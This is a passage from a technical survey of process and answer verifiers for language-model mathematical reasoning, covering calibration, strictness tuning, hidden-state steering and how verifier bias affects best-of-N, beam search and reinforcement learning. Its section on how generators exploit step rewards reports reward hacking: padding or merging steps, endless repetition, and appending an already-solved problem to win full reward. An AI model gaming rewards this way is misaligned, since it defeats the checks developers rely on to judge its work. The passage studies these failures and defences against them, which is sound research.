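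The correction worked less well on problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, where the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were right. The share of right answers may explain both results. In the data used for the correction, 36% of the solutions were right. Qwen3-1.7B probably did better than that on its ordinary training problems, since it solved 72% of MATH500 before training. Scores fitted to the 36% rate would then be too low on the ordinary problems and too high on the hard ones. If the hard problems differed from the correction data only in the share of right answers, subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds of every score would correct the scores on the hard problems.

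Changing the subject can also require new labels. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the correction fitted on mathematics to code, the judge's ECE was 0.142. Only 74% of the programs it had originally scored above 0.9 were right. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute much of the overconfidence to the judge's inability to run the code, because a program can look right and still fail a hidden test.

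## Adjusting strictness without retraining

A developer can make a verifier stricter or more lenient without changing its weights. The methods that use the least compute only move the verifier along its ROC curve, so they trade missed errors against false rejections. Some methods that use more compute also catch more errors at the same false rejection rate.

### Moving the cutoff

The easiest way to adjust a scalar verifier's strictness is to change its cutoff, which only trades one kind of error for the other. In *FreePRM* (2025), a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions fell gradually as the cutoff rose, and F1 was highest at 0.9, well above the usual 0.5.

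Some teams tune the cutoff on the same solutions they use for testing. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* chose cutoffs for three competing methods by their F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gives those methods a small advantage on that part.

A developer who mainly wants to limit false rejections can set the cutoff using only correct solutions. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120B check 100 correct solutions from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Each solution's score was the number of checks, out of 16, that rejected it. To keep false rejections below 5% with 90% confidence, they set the cutoff at the second-highest of the 100 scores and reject a new solution only if it scores higher. A cutoff at the sixth-highest score would reject at most 5% of this sample, but the true false-rejection rate could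 easily be higher.

In this case, at least two correct solutions had failed all 16 checks, so no solution could score above the cutoff and the verifier had to pass everything. With a limit of 10%, it rejected 17 of 58 wrong solutions and one of 50 correct ones in a separate test.

A verifier can also decline to give a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set a limit on uncertainty so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives stays below a chosen level. This judge checks answers rather than steps, and someone else has to decide the cases it skips.

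### Asking for a more critical check

Critical prompts require almost no extra resources, but they don't transfer well. The prompt that helped on ProcessBench failed to improve Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on Hard2Verify, so Zhou and colleagues switched to one that tells the model to act as a strict mathematics grader. The share of errors Qwen3-8B located then rose from 12.8% to 18.0%, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 94.0% to 78.6%. With 158 wrong and 42 correct solutions, that is about eight more errors located and six or seven fewer correct solutions passed.

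F1 rose from 22.4 to 29.1 because it rewards balance, but the verifier seems mostly to have traded one kind of error for another. On ProcessBench, the critical prompt may also have improved Qwen3-8B's ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, so a developer has to test each prompt on the kind of solutions the verifier will score.

### Majority voting

On Hard2Verify, a majority vote over eight checks raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on correct solutions from 78.6% to 92.1%. The share of errors the model located rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%, and the vote took nearly eight times as much computation.

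Voting strengthens the verdict the verifier usually gives, as it does with majority-voted training labels. It therefore removes occasional false rejections but doesn't help with errors the verifier usually misses. On ProcessBench, a single check by Qwen3-8B located 61% of errors on average. Four votes raised this to 64% and left the pass rate almost unchanged.

Longer reasoning seems to be a better use of computation than voting on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify*, voting over 4 to 16 short checks hardly changed gpt-oss-20B's step-level F1, while setting the model to reason for longer raised it from 59.7 to 70.9. Nie and colleagues also found that the gains from voting level off. With false rejections capped at 5%, going from 16 to 64 votes changed the share of wrong Putnam solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%.

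### Accepting only after several passes

A stricter rule accepts a solution only if every check passes it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used this rule for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A model writes a solution and improves it, then a verifier lists any issues. An optional review removes false alarms from the list, and the model revises the solution. The pipeline repeats this loop and accepts a solution only after five clean checks.

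Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the five checks, because the pipeline also revises solutions, and Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates.

If a verifier misses 30% of wrong solutions and its checks are independent, a wrong solution passes all five of five checks with probability 0.3^5, or 0.2%. Requiring a solution to pass all five also rejects more correct solutions. If a correct solution passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all five 77% of the time.

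Repeated checks of the same solution aren't independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose the verifier misses the hardest fifth of wrong solutions 90% of the time and the rest 15% of the time, for an average miss rate of 30%. The hard cases make up 60% of the wrong solutions that pass the first check, which raises the miss rate on the second check to 60%. After five checks, about 12% of the wrong solutions remain, roughly 50 times as many as if the checks were independent.

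Han (2026) works out the general case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. The table shows the share of accepted solutions that are correct when half of all solutions are correct and a single check accepts 30% of the incorrect ones. The first two columns of results assume that correct solutions always pass. The last column assumes that they pass 67% of checks on average, with some more likely to pass than others.

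| Passes required | Independent checks | Correlated checks | Correlated checks with false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

In the last column, requiring more than five passes lowers the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which falls to 62.3% at 20 passes. The verifier almost always passes the wrong solutions that remain, while few correct solutions pass that reliably. If the verifier never catches a tenth of the wrong solutions, the correct share cannot exceed 91% however many passes are required, even if the verifier never rejects a correct solution.

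These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, not from real verifiers, but a developer can estimate the correlation by checking each wrong solution twice. If 30% pass each check and 18% pass both, the checks are clearly dependent, since only 9% would pass both if the checks were independent. Han recommends adding a different kind of verifier, or a tool such as a program that tests the answer, instead of more checks by the same model. False rejections matter less in a pipeline that can generate another solution, because they delay the answer rather than lose it.

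*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes repeated checks less alike by changing what each one covers. Its progressive method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once a check finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this raised GPT-5-mini's rejection rate on wrong proofs from about 66% to 82% and lowered its pass rate on correct ones from 91.7% to 85.0%. Under the equal-variance assumption, d′ rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, while c fell from 0.49 to 0.07, so most of the change was extra strictness.

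Some of the apparent false rejections were justified. Of 20 GPT-5-mini rejections reviewed manually, ten identified critical errors that the benchmark's graders had missed, and four were nonsense. Of 20 from the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. A rule that rejects on any objection is therefore much safer with a strong verifier.

### Steering the verifier's hidden states

VerifySteer, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in May 2026, changes a generative verifier's internal computation while the verifier writes. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A verifier usually writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the hidden state at the blank line already encodes whether the verifier is likely to pass or fail the next step.

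They compute a strict direction as follows:

1. Take 500 wrong solutions and have the verifier check each one 16 times.
2. Keep the solutions where at least one check passed everything and at least one located the error exactly.
3. In those checks, find the paragraph about the wrong step and record the hidden state at the blank line before it.
4. Average the hidden states that preceded a correct rejection, and subtract the average of those that preceded a false acceptance.

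The lenient direction comes from 500 correct solutions in the same way. It is the average before a correct acceptance minus the average before a false rejection.

During a new check, the method adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden state at a blank line, then rescales the result to the hidden state's original length. For Qwen3-8B, it does this at layers 22 and 23 of 36. The generated text stays coherent and often includes a reason for the new verdict. In one case, the verifier had accepted a wrong simplification, but after steering it redid the arithmetic and found the mistake.

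Using one direction everywhere also trades one type of error for another. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the best strict setting cut false acceptances by 33.3% but increased false rejections, while the best lenient setting cut false rejections by 56.5% but increased false acceptances.

VerifySteer therefore adds a probe, a small neural network that reads the hidden states for the problem and solution before the check begins and estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, an estimate of 0.5 or below selects the strict direction, 0.7 or above selects the lenient one, and anything in between leaves the verifier unchanged. At each blank line, a gate measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the chosen direction, and skips the intervention if they already point the same way.

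The table compares VerifySteer to the same prompts used alone or with voting. Computation is in trillions of operations per solution, and the ProcessBench rates are averages over the benchmark's four parts.

| Verifier and benchmark | Method | Errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | Critical prompt | 60.6% | 83.2% | 69.9 | 21.3 |
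| | Four votes | 64.3% | 82.8% | 72.2 | 84.1 |
| | VerifySteer | 63.7% | 83.7% | 72.3 | 21.2 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | Its training prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 | 7.7 |
| | Eight votes | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| | VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 | 9.9 |

VerifySteer matched voting on ProcessBench with a quarter of the computation. It helped FARE-20B, already fine-tuned as an evaluator, both locate more errors and pass more correct solutions, so it didn't just trade one type of error for the other. Much of the improvement probably comes from the probe, because it adds a second assessment of the solution. When Zhou and colleagues instead steered Qwen3-8B to be stricter on every solution, it located about as many errors but passed far fewer correct solutions. A useful control would be to give the probe's estimate to an unsteered verifier.

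The ProcessBench gain of 2.4 points may be slightly optimistic, since the team used the benchmark's GSM8K part to choose the layers and set different steering strengths for easy and hard parts. The computation figures leave out the setup, which for ProcessBench meant running 16 checks on each of more than 10,000 labelled solutions. The method also works only if the developer can access the model's hidden states.

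### Checking each proposed error

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues released in October 2026, is for problems where correct solutions are rare and experts must review whatever the verifier passes. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping false rejections below a set limit. If p is the share of solutions that are correct, the number that experts review for each correct one they find is

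1 + (1 − p)(1 − share of wrong solutions rejected) / (p × (1 − false rejection rate))

Suppose 5% of solutions are correct and the false rejection rate is 5%. On Putnam problems, voting rejects 38.4% of wrong solutions and OSVerify rejects 70.4%. At those rates, experts would review about 13 accepted solutions per correct one with voting and about 7 with OSVerify.

OSVerify uses a proposer and a validator, which can be the same model with different prompts. The proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then in its halves and quarters, always with the full text in view. The validator receives one proposed error at a time and classifies it 16 times as unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any proposed error receives. In the pens and notebooks example, the proposer might list the false sum in step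 3 and a missing unit in step 1. The validator should dismiss the missing unit, so only the false sum would count against the solution.

The developer can limit false rejections by setting a cutoff on this score, using only correct solutions. With a 5% target for false rejections, voting could meet the target only by accepting every solution, while OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong Putnam solutions and two of the 50 correct ones.

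The main results use the cutoff that performed best on the test data for both methods. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120B rejected with false rejections capped at 5%. FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 16 checks | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, validator trained with reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

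Every method has the same cap, so these gains reflect better discrimination rather than extra strictness. More computation doesn't explain them either, because with both methods using about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, the best voting setup rejected 41.4% of wrong solutions and the best untrained OSVerify setup rejected 86.2%.

Nie and colleagues also report that AUROC on FirstProof-Eval was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging proposed errors. This supports their idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one, but the two figures measure different tasks. The 0.68 is based on human labels for 94 solutions, while the 0.90 is based on another model's labels for the proposed errors and so excludes errors that the proposer missed.

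The Putnam gains may come partly from differences in writing style, since the correct solutions are official ones and the wrong ones came from language models. These differences could especially help the trained validator, whose training data included other Putnam solutions. Training added 19 points on Putnam but only 4 on FirstProof-Eval, and it slightly lowered the result on Hard2Verify.

A tight limit on false rejections also requires accurate labels. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that five of the 42 solutions labelled correct were wrong. A verifier that made no mistakes would reject those five, so its false rejection rate would be 12% under the original labels.

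## What verifier bias does to selection, search and training

The rule that combines step scores into a solution score can turn a small bias in the step scores into a large bias in the solution score. The table applies four such rules to a verifier that judges each step separately.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 correct steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
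| 5 steps, an early wrong one at 0.65, the rest at 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 20 steps, an early wrong one at 0.05, the rest at 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the short wrong solution above the long correct one. If 97% of the steps that score 0.97 are correct, the long solution has only a 54% chance of being free of errors, and the penalty is fair. If 99.5% of them are correct, that chance is about 90%, and the verifier's slight underconfidence on each step has put a good solution below a wrong one.

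Calibration can matter for best-of-N even when the step scores are in the right order. Suppose one solution has twenty steps scored 0.97 and another has five scored 0.85. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.54 and 0.44, so the first solution is selected. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the step scores to 0.85 and 0.70 without changing their order, but the products become 0.04 and 0.17, so the second is selected. Selecting by the lowest step score would give the first solution in both cases.

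The minimum also has a length bias, because one false rejection is enough to lower a solution's score, and a long solution gives the verifier more chances to make one. The mean puts too little weight on a single rejection. It scores the third solution 0.92, although the verifier rates one step as almost certainly wrong, and adding easy steps would raise the score further. The last score does not reflect early errors unless the verifier scores the whole solution up to that point.

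### The limit on best-of-N

A yes-or-no verifier doesn't rank the solutions it passes, so best-of-N picks one of them at random. With enough samples at least one will pass, and accuracy approaches the share of passing solutions that are correct. That share is p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a], where p is the share of all solutions that are correct, a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate, both measured on whole solutions.

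Take 1,000 solutions with p = 0.2. If a = 0.2 and b = 0, all 200 correct solutions pass, along with 160 of the 800 wrong ones. Accuracy can't exceed 200/360, or 56%, however many solutions the generator writes. Agrawal and colleagues, who developed PRISM, prove the general result that without false rejections the limit is

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

They also prove that if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution (a = 0), accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, for any false rejection rate b below 1. For example, if each sample has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2) and the verifier rejects half of the correct solutions (b = 0.5), the chance that at least one correct solution passes is 57% with eight samples and 97% with 32. They conclude that false rejections only slow the search, while false acceptances limit the accuracy it can reach.

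The second half of that conclusion holds only when a is exactly zero. A verifier that makes both kinds of error passes a share p(1 − b) of correct solutions and a share (1 − p)a of wrong ones, so the limit is

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Once a is above zero, false rejections lower the limit too. The table shows it for p = 0.2.

| False acceptance rate | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
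| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27% | 20% |

Suppose a sampled solution is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of incorrect solutions and rejects a fraction b of correct ones. The odds that a solution chosen from those it accepts is correct are then p/(1 − p) multiplied by (1 − b)/a. Rejecting half of the correct solutions instead of none therefore halves the odds, as does doubling the false acceptance rate.

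A stricter cutoff still tends to help, because it usually cuts a by a larger factor than it cuts 1 − b. With a d′ of 1.5 and p = 0.2, a cutoff that makes both error rates 23% gives a limit of 46%. A stricter cutoff that passes 7% of wrong solutions and fails 49% of correct ones raises the limit to about 65%, but it requires more samples.

A scalar verifier may have no such limit on accuracy. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so drawing more samples works like raising the cutoff. If the highest scores go almost only to correct solutions, accuracy keeps rising. The limit returns if some wrong solutions score as high as the best correct ones, as they would if the verifier always missed a certain kind of mistake.

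The formula also assumes independent samples from one problem, with a single value of p. Suppose a generator solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest. The average p is 0.2, but with a = 0.2 and b = 0, the average limit is 38%, not the 56% that the formula gives for p = 0.2.

A developer also cannot put step-level error rates into the formula, because the same step rates are consistent with very different values of a. On PRMBench, the Qwen team's verifier passed 69.3% of wrong steps and failed 4.3% of correct ones. If it judged steps independently and a solution passed only when every step did, a ten-step solution would pass 47% of the time with one wrong step and 24% with three.

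### PRISM in use

PRISM fine-tunes the Qwen team's verifier on pairs of steps, which mainly made it stricter. Agrawal and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned verifiers in best-of-N and beam search on 100 problems from MATH500, on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They report that PRISM improved results in every setting, by up to 33% for best-of-N and up to 22% for beam search.

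These tests used a weighted vote instead of the theorem's plain best-of-N. The team added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the largest total. Making the verifier stricter can improve this vote without changing how it ranks solutions. Suppose five solutions share a wrong answer and score 0.5 each, while three share the right answer and score 0.8 each. The wrong answer wins by 2.5 to 2.4. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds of every score changes the scores to 0.27 and 0.60, and the right answer wins by 1.8 to 1.3. A useful control would be the original verifier with its scores shifted down this way.

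In beam search, false acceptances waste places in the beam on flawed partial solutions. False rejections can permanently remove correct ones, because beam search doesn't return to a partial solution it has dropped. If the only correct partial solution has a 97% chance of surviving each of twenty rounds, it has a 54% chance of surviving them all.

In the third test, the team used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator, with rewards from either the original verifier or PRISM. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports identical figures for the original verifier and adds a generator rewarded only for its final answer. Because the figures match, the third row is probably comparable.

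| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| PRISM | 42.5% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Final answer only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |

PRISM did better than the original verifier on three benchmarks and slightly worse on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, and on OlympiadBench. The drops are about one problem on Minerva and seven on OlympiadBench if the tests had their usual 272 and 675 problems. The generators solved no AIME problems in any of the three conditions. More importantly, checking the final answer (last row) worked far better than either verifier, so PRISM recovered only part of what the generator lost by training on step scores. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, *VeriGate* found almost no gap between rewards from the original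 verifier and rewards for the final answer.

### How generators exploit step rewards

Best-of-N can only choose among solutions the generator has already written, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the generator writes and can therefore make a verifier's mistakes more common.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible generator writes each step with a probability proportional to

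original probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, a correct step that scores 0.9 and a wrong alternative that scores 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the correct step by e^8, or about 3,000. If a lenient verifier gives the wrong step 0.8, the factor is only 2.7. If it gives the wrong step 1.0, training favours the error by the same factor.

Adding 0.1 to the score of every alternative doesn't change their ranking, so uniform leniency is harmless in a single choice. The generator can exploit a bias that varies with something it controls, such as wording, repetition or the number of steps. When positive step scores are summed, every extra step raises the total, so ten steps at 0.9 total 9 and twenty total 18. When the logarithms of the scores are summed, every step scored below 1 lowers the total, so ten steps at 0.9 total −1.05, while a solution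 written as a single step at 0.9 totals −0.11.

Rahman and colleagues saw generators exploit rewards by writing more steps or fewer, depending on the reward design. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the solution 60%, both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. If correct steps score 1 and wrong steps 0, a five-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.8, and adding fifteen easy correct steps raises the average to 0.95. Another reward design, without a penalty on the number of steps, led the generator to write everything as one step.

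They also found a cruder exploit, in which the generator failed at the given problem and then appended a different problem that was already solved. The verifier gave the whole response a reward of 1. Requiring a fixed format prevents this, but the team had to discover the exploit before they could add that requirement.

*Linking Process to Outcome*, the conditional reward modelling (CRM) paper, compares three training objectives for verifiers used in reinforcement learning without a reward for correct final answers. With the cross-entropy and PQM verifiers, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the generator's output became very long and almost entirely repetitive. In one case, the generator made an error while solving a problem about the sum of nine terms of a sequence, then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

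The team measured repetition by computing the share of two-word and three-word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones, and taking the larger share. It came close to its maximum of 1 with the cross-entropy and PQM verifiers, but training stayed stable with CRM. The table shows the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter generator.

| Reward | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
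|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy verifier | 71.6% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| PQM verifier | 72.0% | 34.3% | 13.3% | 52.5% |
| CRM verifier | 77.8% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |
| CRM and right final answers | 80.4% | 42.1% | 33.3% | 72.5% |

Part of CRM's advantage may come from the sign of its rewards. CRM gives each step the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so repeating a sentence can't earn anything. That can't be the full explanation, because CRM still did better when the team put the cross-entropy verifier's scores in the same form. A reward that is never positive also favours fewer steps, although the CRM team did not report a collapse into single-step solutions. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 43.3% to 33.3% in the last row amounts to three problems.)

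### Keeping the final answer in charge

Where a program can check the final answer, developers can limit how much a biased verifier influences training. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PROGRS. The generator writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's training signal is

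outcome advantage + λ × centred process score

PROGRS combines the outcome advantage from GRPO with a process score weighted by λ. It centres the process scores of wrong solutions by subtracting their average within the group, and leaves the scores of correct solutions unchanged.

In one example, the generator had to find the maximum of an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, although the maximum is about 0.81. The argument was orderly, and the verifier gave it 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong solutions in the group, 0.643, left a centred score of 0.093.

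Centring removes the upward bias shared by all wrong solutions to a problem, but it doesn't correct their ranking. If every solution in the group is wrong, the outcome advantage is zero and the generator learns only from the process score. Training would then make the flawed argument above more likely, because it scored higher than the other wrong solutions.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on the hardest MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem. Their process scores came from the Qwen team's verifier with Park and colleagues' quantile correction, and included a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring steps.

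| Reward | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% | 22.1% | 10.7% |

Without centring, the process scores gave no benefit on MATH500 or OlympiadBench, even though the verifier had already been through a calibration step. Centring raised accuracy on all five benchmarks. PROGRS compared less favourably with other methods that use process scores. Published results for two of them were 30.0% and 28.6% on Minerva with the same base model, although their training set-ups differed. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, PROGRS reached 57.0% on AMC, while one of the runs trained with final-answer rewards reached 66.0%.

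Centring appears to change the expected update, although the paper argues that it only reduces noise. Subtracting a constant has no expected effect when it applies to every sampled solution, but here it applies only to the wrong ones. The term that centring removes would, on average, make wrong answers more likely. Removing it changes the direction of training, which explains the gains better than reduced noise does.

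*VeriGate* goes further by using the process verifier only when every solution in the group is wrong. When a group contains both correct and wrong solutions, training is ordinary GRPO. The method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 71.1% to 72.1% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 41.6% on MATH500. Most of the protection comes from the gate. Adding it to the simplest process reward, the product of the step scores, raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0%.

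In *VeriGate*, Agrawal and colleagues also checked for exploitation by scoring the generators' solutions with a second verifier.

| Training reward | Qwen verifier's score | Math-Shepherd verifier's score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Qwen step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The generator trained on the product had learned to write solutions that the Qwen verifier scored highly but the other verifier did not. Its share of right answers was at least as large as VeriGate's, but this is weak evidence because both generators failed on almost all of these problems. Scoring with a second verifier is an easy test for exploitation, provided the two verifiers don't make the same errors. Both PROGRS and VeriGate still rely on the process verifier when every solution to a problem is wrong, which tends to happen on the hard problems where verifiers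 are least accurate.

### Best-of-N as a test of a verifier

Zhang and colleagues show that best-of-N accuracy, which many developers use to judge process verifiers, can be misleading. They had verifiers choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, and compared each verifier's average accuracy with its F1 on ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
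|---|---|---|
| 7B, rollout labels (Qwen data) | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| 7B, judge labels (Qwen data) | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| 7B, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (scores whole solutions) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scores steps) | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The three 7-billion-parameter verifiers rank in opposite orders by best-of-8 and by F1. Their best-of-8 scores differ very little, though, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. The two larger models are almost level in best-of-8, but the one trained to score steps has twice the F1 of the other.

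Best-of-N evaluation counts a right answer as correct even when it follows from flawed steps. Suppose three of eight solutions reach the right answer, and all three contain a flaw. A perfect step checker rejects all eight, and picking one at random then gives the right answer 37.5% of the time. A verifier that misses the flaws but scores right answers highest selects a right answer every time.

Some process verifiers seem to have drifted towards scoring the answer rather than the reasoning. In four published verifiers, including Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd's, the final step, which usually states the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If the minimum step score is used as the solution score, the final step alone determines the score of those solutions. The figure suggests this drift but doesn't prove it, because the final step may contain an error that justifies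 its low score.

Best-of-N is the right test for a verifier that will only select answers, but it doesn't reliably show how well the verifier finds errors or rewards individual steps.

### Scoring steps or whole solutions outside mathematics

A developer selecting answers may not need step scores. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, including law and health. Two judged steps and two judged whole solutions, with one scalar and one generative verifier in each pair. All four started from the same base model.

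On mathematics, the results matched earlier work. With human step labels, the scalar verifier that scored steps beat the one that scored whole solutions, and the generative verifiers beat both. Across the 14 subjects, the two scalar verifiers were about equal. The generative verifier that judged whole solutions was the best, and the one that judged steps was not competitive.

Poorer labels may explain part of the change. The step labels for MMLU-Pro came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instead of people. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the scalar step verifier got much worse, but the generative one did not.

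The generative step verifier probably suffered more from filtering. Like ThinkPRM's, its training data included a written check only if the check matched the label on every step, which is less likely for long solutions. Filtering removed mostly long solutions, leaving 94,156 checks for this verifier and 171,780 for its whole-solution counterpart. The verifier then had to judge long solutions after training on few of them.

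Lee and colleagues also argue that step verifiers accumulate errors over longer solutions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a step verifier's error grows with the number of steps, while a whole-solution verifier's does not. The second result follows largely from assuming that the whole-solution verifier's noise doesn't depend on length. Their measurements partly support the argument. Across subjects, average solution length had a correlation of −0.61 with the generative step verifier's gain over majority voting, but only −0.06 with the scalar step verifier's gain.

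The study also tested the four kinds of verifier on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer, which make up 521 of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions (15.3%). It counted a rejection as a mistake, and the step verifiers did badly. Whether a rejection is a mistake depends on what the verifier is for, because a step verifier that rejects such a solution may have correctly found the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues used the same number of these solutions for the opposite purpose, to credit verifiers that find the flaw. The study supports using a generative whole-solution verifier to select answers in mixed subjects, but it doesn't show that such a verifier is better at finding errors.
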